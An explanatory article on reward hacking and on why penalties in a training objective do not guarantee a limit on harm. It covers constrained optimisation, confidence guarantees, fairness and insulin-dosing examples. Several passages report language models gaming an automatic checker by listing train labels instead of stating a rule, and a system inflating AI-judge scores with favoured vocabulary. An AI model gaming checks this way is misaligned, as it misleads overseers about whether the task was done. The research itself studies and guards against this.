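# Reward hacking and explicit constraints: why penalties in an objective do not guarantee that harmful behaviour is avoided

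## Penalties, constraints and confidence levels

In machine learning, developers choose a number, called the objective, and a training algorithm searches for the policy that makes it as large as possible. A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions or outputs. For example, an insulin pump's policy maps a meal and a blood sugar reading to a dose, and a chatbot's policy is the trained model, which maps a question to a reply. To discourage a harm, developers often measure it, multiply the measurement by a fixed coefficient and subtract the result from the objective. More harmful policies then score lower, so training tends to move away from them.

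Such a penalty can reduce harm considerably, but it does not establish how much harm is acceptable or how confident deployers can be that the trained system stays within that amount. In another family of methods, the user sets a limit on harm and a confidence level, and the procedure returns a policy only if the data show with that confidence that it meets the limit.

### Proxies and reward hacking

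Developers can seldom write down everything they want from a system, so they train it on a proxy, a measurable stand-in. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots, people compare pairs of responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), response quality tends to rise with the proxy score early in training. Stronger optimisation then tends to push the chatbot towards unusual outputs, of which the reward model saw few examples, and a higher score no longer reliably indicates a better response.

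Reward hacking means raising the proxy in ways that do not serve the intended goal, or that damage it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They call a proxy hackable if some change of policy, from π to π′, raises the proxy return and lowers the true return:

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

The return J is the total reward that a policy collects on average. One example is a robot that should clean three rooms, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning the attic alone raises the proxy return from 0 to 1 and lowers the true return from 2 to 1. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no switch can raise the proxy return and lower the true return, even though the proxy still omits the kitchen.

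The definition concerns whether hacking could happen, which is very hard to rule out. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all randomised policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) consider this too restrictive. They define a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and hacking as occurring when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy.

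*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which language models were given descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a rule that explains the difference, for example that eastbound trains carry a red car. An automatic checker accepted any answer that labelled every train correctly. Some models, including GPT-5, listed the trains with their labels instead of finding a rule, and the checker accepted these answers. GPT-5-mini gave 0 such answers at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. The researchers also trained two copies of one model, changing only the checker. The shortcut became more common with the original checker but stayed near zero with one that renamed the trains before testing the rule.

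Reward hacking can occur without a fall in true performance. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports that a prompt change raised the share of explanations passed by an AI judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system had picked up vocabulary that scored well with the judge, but its precision at identifying defects did not change.

### The penalised problem and the constrained problem

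Let θ stand for a policy, f(θ) for how well it does its task and h(θ) for how much harm it does. The penalised problem is

maximise f(θ) − c·h(θ)

and the constrained problem is

maximise f(θ) subject to h(θ) ≤ limit

The penalty coefficient c is how much of the objective the developer will give up to avoid one unit of harm. An explicit constraint instead sets a limit in the units of the harm itself. A penalty is also called a soft constraint, because the algorithm has an incentive to satisfy it but can still violate it for a large enough gain elsewhere (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*).

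Suppose a company wants at most 5% of a chatbot's outputs to be harmful. Then h(θ) is the share of harmful outputs over all the prompts the chatbot will receive, and the limit is 0.05. The constraint rules out a policy with a harm rate of 6%, however helpful it is. A penalty with c = 10 instead subtracts 0.6 from that policy's score and 0.5 from the score of a policy with a 5% harm rate. The policy with the 6% rate still gets the higher total if its task score is more than 0.1 higher.

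Some penalties in an objective do not measure harm. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, normally maximises the reward model's score minus a weighted penalty for how far the chatbot has moved from a reference model. This penalty is meant to keep the chatbot from moving too far, but a chatbot that stays close to a harmful reference model could still be harmful.

Many systems make a long series of decisions, and harm builds up along the way. The usual mathematical model is a Markov decision process. At each step the system observes a state, takes an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A constrained Markov decision process adds cost functions C₁, …, Cₘ, which score each step for harm much as the reward scores it for success, and a limit dᵢ for each cost. In the notation of *Constrained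 Policy Optimization* (2017), the problem is

maximise J(π) subject to J_Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every i

Here J(π) is the expected sum of rewards under policy π, and J_Cᵢ(π) is the expected sum of the i-th cost. Both sums give less weight to later steps. A policy is feasible if it keeps every cost within its limit, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest J(π).

### Average harm, the risk of a policy and the reliability of training

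"Expected" here means average, and very different patterns of loss can have the same average. Under a $100 limit on average daily loss, one trading program might lose $90 every day, while another loses nothing on 99 days out of 100 and $9,000 on the remaining day. Both average $90, so both satisfy the limit. Limits on averages are popular largely because they are mathematically convenient. Lu and Yi (2026) note in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* that a constrained problem with known transition probabilities reduces to a linear program, but that such a limit does not directly control rare, severe events.

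A chance constraint limits how often a given policy may exceed its budget:

Pr(total cost ≤ d) ≥ 1 − ε

The probability is over the course of events while the policy runs. With a budget d of $100 a day and ε of 0.5%, the program with the steady $90 loss passes, and the other program fails because it exceeds the budget on 1% of days. Lu and Yi describe the chance constraint as the stronger requirement. It is stronger as a check on how often losses exceed the budget, but it doesn't limit how large those losses can be. A program that lost a million dollars one day in a thousand would satisfy this chance constraint but fail the limit on the average.

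The two requirements coincide in the common case where each outcome scores 1 if it breaks the budget and 0 if it does not. The average score is then the probability of a break, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) points out. In the chatbot example, each output is either harmful or not, so the average harm per output equals the probability that an output is harmful, which is 5%. The two requirements differ again when harm comes in degrees or accumulates over many steps.

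Low average harm and low risk are both properties of a policy, and a policy has them or lacks them whether or not anyone has checked. Classical chance-constrained optimisation assumes that the user knows the probability distribution behind the uncertain events. In machine learning the user typically has only a sample from it. Thomas and colleagues therefore separate the probability that a policy will do harm from the probability that a training algorithm will return a policy with a high probability of doing harm. Their later paper, published in *Science* in 2019 (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*), states the requirement on the algorithm as

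Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

The symbols mean the following:

- D is the data, all of it. It is random, because another sample from the same source would have contained different examples.
- a is the algorithm, meaning the whole procedure that leads from data to a policy, and a(D) is the policy it returns when it runs on D.
- g is the harm measure. It assigns each policy a number, and zero or below is acceptable. For the chatbot, g(θ) = h(θ) − 0.05. This is the true harm rate minus the limit, which may differ from the rate in whatever sample the developers examined.
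- δ is the largest probability of failure that the user will accept, and 1 − δ is the confidence level. At 95% confidence, δ = 0.05.

If the algorithm makes no random choices of its own, the only randomness is in the dataset D. Once the algorithm has run on that data, the policy either respects the limit or breaks it. The 95% describes how reliable the procedure is over repeated runs. If the company collected many fresh datasets and trained on each, at least 95% of the runs would, in the long run, avoid returning a chatbot with a harm rate above 5%.

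In this example, one 5% is a share of outputs and the other is a share of training runs. The company could set them independently, for example by asking for a harm rate of at most 1% at 90% confidence. The guarantee also does not limit how bad a failed run can be. If every failed run produced a chatbot that was always harmful, the harm rate averaged over runs could reach 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 100%, or 9.75%.

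Some probability of failure has to remain, because finite data can mislead. A chatbot with a true harm rate of 8% will show five or fewer harmful outputs in a random sample of 100 about 18% of the time. The project's website, UMass' *AI Safety*, notes that an algorithm that needed certainty could never act. Thomas and colleagues use the term "Seldonian" for an algorithm that meets the requirement. Such an algorithm may return no policy when the evidence is too weak.

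Chance constraints and guarantees on training can also appear together. For problems with finitely many states and actions, and under some further assumptions, Lu and Yi prove that with enough samples their algorithm has a probability of at least 1 − ζ of returning a policy that meets its chance constraint. The probability 1 − ζ concerns the training data, while the one in the chance constraint concerns what happens when the policy runs. *SMC-ES* (2026), a method for building control policies, gives a guarantee with the same structure. With confidence at least 1 − δ, the probability that the returned policy breaks a safety constraint or earns less than a declared minimum reward is at most ε. Setting both ε and δ to 0.05 gives the form of the chatbot example, with the minimum reward as an extra condition.

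The notation can confuse newcomers because Lu and Yi use δ for the risk of a policy, whereas Thomas and colleagues use it for the risk of a bad training run. Constraints stated in words can also be ambiguous. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) gives "the probability of causing harm should be at most 5%" as an example of a Seldonian constraint, which a reader could take to be about one chatbot's outputs or about the procedure that trained it.

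A method can also have a chance constraint without a confidence level. Tangri and Calliess prove bounds on how far their algorithm can overshoot its limits during training, but they acknowledge that the bounds omit the error from estimating costs on sampled runs. A confidence level has to cover that error when the sample is finite.

### What a penalty leaves open

A penalty can lower harm, but by itself it neither sets a limit on harm nor establishes confidence that the limit is met. In the chatbot example, the developer needs a harm rate of at most 5%, at 95% confidence, and neither figure appears in f(θ) − c·h(θ). A developer could train with a penalty and then test the result on fresh data against the 5% limit, using proper statistics. That procedure could be sound, but the limit and the confidence would come from the test.

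Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers should use constraints for non-negotiable requirements. They concede that a policy that satisfies a constraint on its training data may still violate it on new data, but add that penalties do no better in this respect. A constraint therefore sets the limit, but confidence that the policy will stay within it on new data has to come from a statistical argument about the data.

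Reward hacking is a different failure from weak assurance, which is a lack of good grounds for believing that true harm is below the limit. If the company measures harm perfectly but examines only 50 outputs, it may well deploy a chatbot that breaks the 5% limit, even though no proxy has been hacked. If it examines a million outputs with a harm detector that misses one kind of harmful advice, the statistics will be excellent, but the chatbot may still give that advice. Both failures can occur together, as when a developer penalises the score of a faulty detector, sees the score fall, and has neither a limit to compare it with nor a test on fresh data.

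The remedies differ too. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that keeping a policy close to its base policy, in a particular mathematical sense, gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. This addresses reward hacking but does not enforce a 5% limit. They also object that constraints merely shift the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints. Thomas and colleagues accept part of this when they say that their framework does not address harmful behaviour the user never considered. More data helps with weak assurance, because larger samples give a more precise estimate of the harm rate, but it helps much less with a faulty measure. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies training on rewards from an automatic checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers. It proves that the full record of such training has the same distribution whether or not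 some of the accepted answers are wrong, so further feedback from the same checker cannot reveal the errors. Finding them requires outside information, such as an audit of individual answers.

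## A fixed penalty sets a rate of exchange, not a limit

A fixed penalty could give the wrong result even if developers could measure harm without error and knew exactly how well every policy would perform. The penalty coefficient sets how much performance on the main objective is worth giving up to avoid one unit of harm. The harm that remains therefore depends on how much performance each further reduction would sacrifice.

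Ramirez and colleagues argue that a fixed penalty is a poor substitute for a non-negotiable requirement. In some problems no penalty coefficient leads to the constrained solution, and in others finding a suitable one takes many training runs. They also object that a penalty lets training trade the requirement away for better performance.

### A problem that no coefficient solves

Their simplest example has one adjustable number, x, between 0 and π/2. Let cos x be the task loss, which training should make small, and let sin x be the harm. The constrained problem is

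minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε

where the limit ε lies between 0 and 1. As x rises from 0 to π/2, the loss falls from 1 to 0 and the harm rises from 0 to 1. The best permitted choice is therefore the largest x that respects the limit. For ε = 0.5 this is x = π/6, where the harm is exactly 0.5 and the loss is about 0.87.

Because the objective is now a loss, the developer adds the penalty instead of subtracting it:

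minimise cos x + c·sin x

This total equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. Between those points its second derivative, −cos x − c·sin x, is negative, so the minimum is always at one of the two endpoints. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where the harm is greatest. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where there is no harm but the loss is greatest. Raising c from 0.99 to 1.01 moves the harm at the minimum from 1 to 0, and no value of c puts the minimum at π/6.

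A natural candidate for c is the Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best achievable loss would fall if the developer loosened the limit slightly. For ε = 0.5 it is about 0.58. With c = 0.58 the graph is level at π/6, but that point is a maximum. The total there is 1.15, compared with 0.58 at π/2.

The same failure has a geometric explanation. Plotted as harm against loss, the available choices form a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin. Minimising a weighted sum is like moving a straight line of fixed slope towards the origin until it is about to leave the curve. The last point it touches is always an end of the arc. Ramirez and colleagues explain that, in general, a fixed weighted sum cannot reach the parts of a trade-off curve that bulge in this way. To check whether the curve bulges near the limit, the developer would need to know the best loss at that limit, which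 would mean solving the constrained problem first.

The example is artificial and proves only that the failure is possible. But neural network objectives are rarely convex, so developers have no general theorem that rules it out.

### The cost of finding a coefficient

To illustrate the search for a coefficient, Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits with at most 50% of its weights active. A phone maker might set a size limit like this. The example doesn't involve a harm, but it suits the argument because developers can directly calculate a network's density (its share of active weights).

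The researchers started with one coefficient that left the network too dense and one that made it too sparse. They repeatedly tried the midpoint on a logarithmic scale until the density came within one percentage point of the target. This took seven complete training runs.

| Run | Coefficient c | Active weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.0316 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
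| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

The last network slightly exceeded the stated limit but was within the tolerance, while the network from run 6 had met the limit. All seven networks reached a training accuracy of at least 99.96%, so on this easy task a much sparser network lost almost no training accuracy. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much computation the search takes than of how much harm a poor coefficient does. Training a small network seven times is practical, but it might not be for a model that takes weeks to train.

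The experiment replicates one in *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues, 2022), which took at least six full runs even though the starting coefficients were chosen on either side of the target. With a larger image classifier, the density stayed above 80% as the coefficient rose through several orders of magnitude, then fell suddenly below 40%. A developer who multiplies such a coefficient by ten and sees no change has little idea what the next tenfold increase will do. A method that adjusts the coefficient during training came close to each target in a single run.

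Several requirements make the search harder, because the developer has to choose the coefficients jointly. Gallego-Posada and colleagues set separate limits for 48 layers of one network and did not attempt the penalty version of that experiment. They also found two terms interfering with each other. Training could easily reduce weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, by switching off whole groups of weights. One layer was allowed to keep up to 70% of its groups active, but about 60% were switched off, twice as many as the limit required. They fixed this by stopping weight decay from influencing the switches.

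The meaning of a coefficient depends on the units used to measure both task score and harm. In the chatbot example, c is the number of task-score points that the developer would give up to lower the harm rate from 100% to zero. If the developer multiplies every score by ten, c must also be ten times larger to preserve the same trade-off, but the 5% limit on the harm rate stays the same.

The units used to measure harm matter in the same way. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) describes an agent that had to explore its surroundings as widely as possible while avoiding holes. When the researchers assigned a smaller harm value to each hole, they had to raise the penalty coefficient to get similar behaviour.

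### A fairness penalty with the numbers worked out

Thomas and colleagues use an example in which a company predicts job applicants' aptitude from a numerical measure of résumé quality. The applicants belong to two groups of equal size. Aptitude is normally distributed with variance 1 in both groups, with a mean of 1 in group A and −1 in group B. Résumé quality equals aptitude plus random noise, also with variance 1. The company does not know which group a new applicant belongs to, and it uses a straight line to make its predictions.

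The measure of unfairness is the gap between the groups' average prediction errors. Group B may get lower predictions on average because its average aptitude is lower. The gap shows whether the line overestimates one group relative to the other.

The line with the smallest mean squared error multiplies résumé quality by 2/3. It predicts an average aptitude of 0.67 for group A, whose actual average is 1, and −0.67 for group B, whose actual average is −1. The line underestimates A by a third of a point and overestimates B by the same amount, a gap of 0.67 between the two errors. Thomas and colleagues generated 10,000 training sets of 1,000 applicants each, fitted a line to each set and found the same average gap.

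The gap comes from the objective itself. Because résumés are noisy, the most accurate predictions lie closer to the overall average than the résumés suggest, which puts the group with the higher aptitude at a disadvantage. Several common explanations do not apply, because the groups are equally represented, the aptitude records are unbiased, no curve would predict better than the line, and the gap would remain with infinite data.

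The company could discourage the gap with a penalty, and the stated distributions are enough to calculate the result. By symmetry, the best line has the form: prediction = b × quality. Its gap is 2(1 − b), and its mean squared error is 3b² − 4b + 2. Adding c times the squared gap to the error and minimising over b gives

gap = 4/(6 + 8c)

Suppose the company will accept a gap of at most 0.10. A coefficient of 4.25 gives exactly that. A coefficient half as large gives a gap of 0.17, which exceeds the limit. One twice as large reduces the gap to 0.05, which is smaller than the company needs, and raises the mean squared error from 0.91 to 0.95.

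Now suppose that the company switches to a cruder way of scoring résumés and the variance of the noise rises from 1 to 4. The mean squared error becomes 6b² − 4b + 2, and

gap = 16/(12 + 8c)

The old coefficient of 4.25 now gives a gap of 0.35, more than three times the limit. To bring the gap back to 0.10, the company would have to raise c to 18.5. It would not have to change the limit. The gap is 2(1 − b) at either noise level, so a slope of 0.95 keeps it at 0.10 in both cases.

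The coefficient also depends on how the developer writes the penalty. If the penalty applies to the absolute gap instead of the squared gap, c = 0.85 gives a gap of 0.10 in the original problem and 1.05 after the noise increases.

Thomas and colleagues conclude that users can choose a limit more easily than a coefficient. The limit is in the same units as the prediction errors, which the company already understands. The effect of a coefficient depends on how quickly accuracy falls as the gap shrinks, and the company would have to analyse its data further to learn that. Methods that compute a set of efficient trade-offs do not avoid the problem, because someone still has to choose among them.

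### A requirement that training can trade away

Even when a penalty coefficient gives an acceptable result, it doesn't record what the developer required. Ramirez and colleagues describe a classifier that is supposed to have no fairness gap. Its developers could lower the coefficient, accept a small gap to gain accuracy, and report only the accuracy. Lowering the coefficient would look like routine tuning, whereas raising a stated limit from 0 to 0.02 would visibly change the requirement, and outsiders could check whether the system meets the new limit.

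*TherapyGym* (2026) shows how a level of harm can result from tuning the penalty. Its therapy chatbot earned reward for clinical skills and lost reward for safety violations. The researchers tried penalty coefficients of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1. The violation rate was 43% without a penalty and 13% with a coefficient of 0.1. The larger coefficients often made the total reward negative early in training and destabilised training. The researchers chose 0.1 because it preserved the improvement in skills while keeping violations low.

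The penalty removed about 70% of the violations, a substantial benefit, but the coefficient determined the final rate of 13% only indirectly. A clinic that required a rate of at most 5% would have learned from this search only that a coefficient of 0.1 was too weak and that larger values made training unstable.

This objection concerns accountability more than mathematics. Ramirez and colleagues support it with hypothetical cases, not records of developers quietly relaxing their requirements. It applies mainly when the requirement exists only as a penalty, and not when the developer tests the trained system against a stated limit.

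### When the right weight works

Fixed penalties are well justified in convex problems, where the graphs of the loss and the harm are shaped like bowls. Ramirez and colleagues prove that in these problems the constrained solution also minimises the penalised total if the coefficient equals the Lagrange multiplier. If the loss is strictly convex, it is the only solution that does. The résumé problem is of this kind, so a coefficient of 4.25 gives exactly the same line as a limit of 0.10. The company still has to find this coefficient, which changes with the limit and the noise.

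Randomisation can make some non-convex problems behave like convex ones, but a fixed weight can still fail to enforce the limit. In the cosine example, if the system can randomise its choice of x, choosing 0 half of the time and π/2 half of the time gives an average harm of 0.5 and an average loss of 0.5, which is lower than the loss of 0.87 at π/6. With c = 1, this mixture minimises the penalised total, but so does every other mixture of the two points, including always choosing π/2. Training with c = 1 therefore does not favour the mixtures that respect the limit over those that exceed it.

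*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes the same difficulty in a constrained Markov decision process. A robot moves between a base and two sites. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can either stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing between the two available moves by a fair coin toss at every step solves the problem, because the robot then spends a third of its time in each place.

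With fixed rewards instead of requirements, the robot earns 1 point for each step at the base and a fixed number of points for each step at each site. If both sites are worth less than 1 point, the best policy returns to the base every second step, so the two sites together get half of the time instead of two thirds. If one site is worth more than 1 point and more than the other site, the best policy is to stay there forever. If both are worth exactly 1 point, the robot earns the same wherever it goes, so all policies are equally good.

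In constrained Markov decision processes, as in convex problems, the best penalised total at the right weights equals the best reward that any policy can earn within the limits. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that these weights do not necessarily identify the right policy. The optimal policy always maximises the weighted reward, but in the robot's case so does every other policy.

### Penalising only the excess

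The penalties so far charge for all measured harm, including harm within the limit. A developer can instead charge only for the excess. In the cosine example this gives

minimise cos x + w·max(0, sin x − ε)

where w is a fixed weight. This is often called a hinge penalty, because its graph is flat up to the limit and then rises in a straight line. Ramirez and colleagues exclude penalties on violations from their criticism and regard them as a legitimate way to solve constrained problems.

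With ε = 0.5 again, the penalty is zero up to π/6, so the total is cos x, which falls to 0.87 at π/6. Beyond π/6 the graph is an arch, so its lowest point is at one of its two ends. The total is 0.87 at π/6 and 0.5w at π/2. If w exceeds √3 (about 1.73), the first is smaller and the minimum is at π/6, the solution of the constrained problem. Optimisation theorists call such a penalty exact.

An exact penalty includes the limit in its formula, and every sufficiently large weight gives the same answer, so it does not work as a rate of exchange. For a limit of ε, the weight must exceed √((1 + ε)/(1 − ε)), which is 1.11 for a limit of 0.1 and 4.36 for a limit of 0.9. A weight of 5 would therefore work for both.

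The weight may have to be much larger than the Lagrange multiplier. In this example, any weight above the multiplier of 0.58 makes π/6 better than the points immediately around it, but π/2 is better than π/6 until the weight reaches 1.73. *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* (2018) treats local and global exactness separately for this reason. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) proves that any weight above the multiplier is enough if the constrained solution also minimises, over all policies, the loss plus the multiplier times the constraint function. The cosine problem does not meet that condition. Convex problems are easier, and the algorithms in *Hinge-Proximal Stochastic Gradient Methods for Convex Optimization with Functional Constraints* (2025) rely on the fact that a large enough hinge weight leads to a solution of the original problem.

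The hinge penalty can enforce the limit exactly with a finite weight only because it has a corner there. A squared penalty on the excess is smooth, so its slope is almost zero just beyond the limit, and the solution ends up slightly over it. In the cosine example with ε = 0.5, a weight of 10 on the squared excess leaves the harm at 0.531, a weight of 100 leaves it at 0.503, and no finite weight brings it down to 0.5.

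In *Constrained Domain Adaptation for Image Segmentation*, Bateson, Dolz and colleagues (2021) trained networks to outline parts of the body in medical scans, with a squared penalty when the size of an outlined region fell outside set limits. They chose this penalty because they expected methods based on Lagrange multipliers to need a lot of computation and be unstable in networks with millions of parameters. They acknowledge that it does not guarantee that the network will respect the limits. According to *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026), deep learning practitioners largely ignore the question of when a penalty is exact.

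For sequential decisions, *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) proposes adding the cost accumulated so far to the state, so that the policy can consider how much of its budget remains. The method also penalises runs that exceed the budget. If the penalty coefficient is above a finite threshold, every optimal policy meets the limit on expected cost. If the coefficient is infinite, an optimal policy avoids exceeding the budget on any run.

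These results describe the best possible policy under the penalised objective, which training may not find. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, warns that large coefficients can make the estimated direction of improvement noisier and the resulting policies too cautious.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports training a language model with a hinge penalty on unsafe responses. With the penalty's weight fixed at 30, a learned cost model scored every test response on the safe side of the threshold, including responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a model's safety training. With weights that varied between 3 and 10, only about half of the unsafe responses to jailbreak prompts moved to the safe side. The larger weight also substantially reduced many helpfulness scores. Some of that loss may be unavoidable if the model is to meet the limit, and some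 may come from imperfect training, but the comparison doesn't show how much is due to each.

### Preferences without a threshold

Some quantities have no level at which they become unacceptable. A developer might want a chatbot to give shorter replies without considering any particular length a violation. Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties for preferences of this kind and for proxies that have no clear threshold, because a limit would draw a sharper line than the problem justifies. They also accept that penalties fit easily into standard training software and often produce an adequate compromise.

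A fixed penalty also allows a larger gap when reducing the gap sacrifices more accuracy, whereas a limit stays the same. In the résumé example with the noisier scores, the most accurate line has a mean squared error of 1.33. Keeping the gap at 0.10 raises the error to 3.62, which is worse than the error of 2 from predicting an aptitude of zero for everyone (although that would leave a gap of 2). A penalty with c = 4.25 leads to a gap of 0.35 and an error of 2.79. The company should accept this larger gap if it treats fairness as one aim among several and c reflects how much it values a smaller gap, but the system would break a law that set a maximum gap of 0.10.

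## Low measured harm is not low true harm

Developers do not observe a policy's true harm. They run the policy on a sample of cases, measure the harm there and put the estimate into the objective. In practice, therefore, training maximises

f̂(θ) − c·ĥ(θ)

where the hats mark quantities estimated from data. If a developer picks one policy in advance and then tests it on a random sample, the estimate ĥ is correct on average. Training instead compares many policies and keeps the one with the best total, which tends to be a policy whose harm the sample understates. A larger penalty coefficient does not correct this error.

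### Choosing among noisy estimates

In the chatbot example, where the limit is a 5% harm rate, a policy with a true rate of 8% appears to meet the limit in about 18% of random samples of 100 outputs. A developer who tests only one such policy will therefore usually find that it exceeds the limit.

Suppose that training produces 100 policies, each with a true harm rate of 8%, and that the developer tests each on its own sample of 100 outputs. About 18 of them will appear to meet the limit, although none does. At least one is almost certain to appear to meet it, and even with ten policies the probability of this is 86%. The lowest number of harmful outputs among the 100 samples is most often two, which gives the policy that looks safest a measured harm rate of 2%, a quarter of its true rate. In another 100 outputs, that policy would produce eight harmful ones on average.

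This calculation assumes that the sampling errors are independent, but developers often test all their policies on the same prompts, and similar policies tend to fail on the same ones. The average number of false passes is still 18, but some samples produce many and others few or none. Training a neural network also involves far more than 100 candidates. It adjusts millions or billions of numbers, often using the same examples used to estimate harm, so it has many more ways to fit chance features of the sample.

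### Why a larger coefficient does not help

The measured harm of a policy is its true harm plus a sampling error e, so the penalised total is

f̂(θ) − c·h(θ) − c·e(θ)

The penalty coefficient c multiplies both the true harm and the measurement error. If the developer doubles c, a policy gains twice as much from being less harmful, but also twice as much from a sample that happens to understate its harm. Once c is so large that task scores no longer matter, the policy with the lowest measured harm scores highest, and raising c further doesn't change which policy that is.

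Suppose the developer adds one policy with a true harm rate of 4% to the 100 policies with a rate of 8%. Even with a very large penalty coefficient, and with ties broken at random, the safer policy is selected less than one time in five, because at least one of the other 100 often has an equal or lower measured harm rate by chance.

More data helps. With 1,000 outputs per policy, the safer policy wins about 99% of the time, and the probability that a given policy with an 8% harm rate appears to meet the limit falls from 18% to about 0.01%. A large coefficient can then steer training towards policies that are truly less harmful. But the developer cannot tell from c or the penalised total whether the sample was large enough.

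### Penalties on small samples

The résumé example, in which a company predicts applicants' aptitude, shows the same problem in a simple regression. Thomas and colleagues (2017) warn that a penalised fit may produce a line with no gap between the two groups' average errors in the training data but a large gap among new applicants.

Suppose the coefficient is so large that the fitted line has a measured gap of exactly zero. Under the example's distributions, with 100 applicants, half from each group, the true gap still exceeds 0.10 about 62% of the time. With 1,000 applicants, this falls to about 11%, and the company needs roughly 1,600 to bring it below 5%. In a small sample, the noise in the résumés happens to favour one group, and the line that removes the measured gap compensates for this chance difference. Raising the coefficient cannot help, because the measured gap is already zero and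 so the penalty stays at zero.

Thomas and colleagues ran this experiment with 2,000 simulated training sets at each of several sizes. On small training sets, penalised regression often produced lines whose true gap was above 0.10, even with large penalty coefficients. Choosing a coefficient that brought the average gap close to the limit did not prevent this. Penalised regression returns a line however little data it has.

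The researchers also tested penalties on the records of 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting university grades from entrance exam scores. The two groups were men and women, and the limit on the gap was 0.05 grade points. A penalty coefficient of 0.1 left a measured gap of 0.26. A coefficient of 1 reduced it to 0.04, which appears to meet the limit, but they concluded from the error bars that the probability of exceeding the limit was still above 5%.

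A limit on measured harm, like a penalty on it, does not guarantee that true harm is low. In their 2019 paper, Thomas and colleagues used the student records to test Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, two existing methods that train classifiers under explicit fairness limits. With small training samples, both methods often returned classifiers that broke the limits on new data, including the kinds of limits they were designed to enforce.

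### An experiment on insulin doses

The 2019 paper also tested a penalty in a simulation of diabetes treatment. People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin before meals. Too little insulin leaves their blood sugar high, which damages health over time, and too much can lower it enough to cause confusion, coma or death.

Thomas and colleagues used a detailed metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials in early testing. Their main experiment concerned one simulated adult, who ate three meals a day of random sizes at random times. The policy calculated each dose as

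dose = (blood sugar − 108)/CF + carbohydrate/CR

Here 108 is the target blood sugar in milligrams per decilitre, and the carbohydrate in the meal is in grams. A physician has to tune CF and CR for each person, and smaller values mean more insulin. For a 60-gram meal at a blood sugar of 158, settings of CF = 12.5 and CR = 10 give a dose of 10 units, while CF = 10 and CR = 8.5 give about 12. For this patient, the first pair was close to the best possible, and the second caused frequent episodes of low blood sugar.

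The reward already included a penalty for low blood sugar. Every minute, the policy lost reward in proportion to the square of the reading's distance from the target of 108, at twice the rate for readings below the target. A reading of 58 therefore lost twice as much as a reading of 158. The harm measure used only the losses from low readings.

The data came from an initial policy that drew new settings at random each day, with CR between 8.5 and 11 and CF between 10 and 15. This range contained both good and dangerous settings. The algorithms could replace it with any of 27 narrower ranges, each a quarter of its size.

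The researchers used importance sampling to estimate how each alternative would perform. This method reweights records collected under one policy to estimate the results of another. Here it essentially averages the days on which the initial policy drew settings inside the alternative's range, so only about ten of the forty days of records are informative about any one alternative. The estimates were noisy because they relied on so few days and results varied greatly from day to day. The researchers reduced the noise with predictions from an imperfect model of the patient.

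The baseline algorithm returned the alternative with the highest estimated reward. The comparison algorithm used the same estimates but accepted an alternative only if a statistical test indicated, at 95% confidence, that it would not increase low blood sugar. If no alternative passed, it kept the initial policy. The algorithm tested all 27 alternatives on the same records, without held-out data, so it divided the permitted 5% probability of failure into 28 parts, one for each alternative and one for the initial policy. Each part of the test therefore required about 99.8% confidence.

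### What the two algorithms did

Thomas and colleagues ran both algorithms 200 times with amounts of data ranging from five days to a year. With little data, the baseline often returned policies that made low blood sugar more common. It needed roughly 75 days of records before at least 95% of its policies avoided this.

Too small a penalty does not fully explain these failures, because in some runs the baseline's new policy earned less than the initial policy even on the reward that included the penalty. Noisy estimates led the algorithm to choose a worse policy when better ones were available. A heavier penalty might have prevented some failures by favouring lower doses. The researchers did not test this, but they argue that changing the reward is no solution when the algorithm cannot reliably increase it.

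The comparison algorithm never increased low blood sugar in any of the 200 runs, at any amount of data. Zero failures in 200 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%, well below the permitted 5%. The algorithm first changed the policy in some runs after about one month of data, in many from around 75 days, and in every run with about five months.

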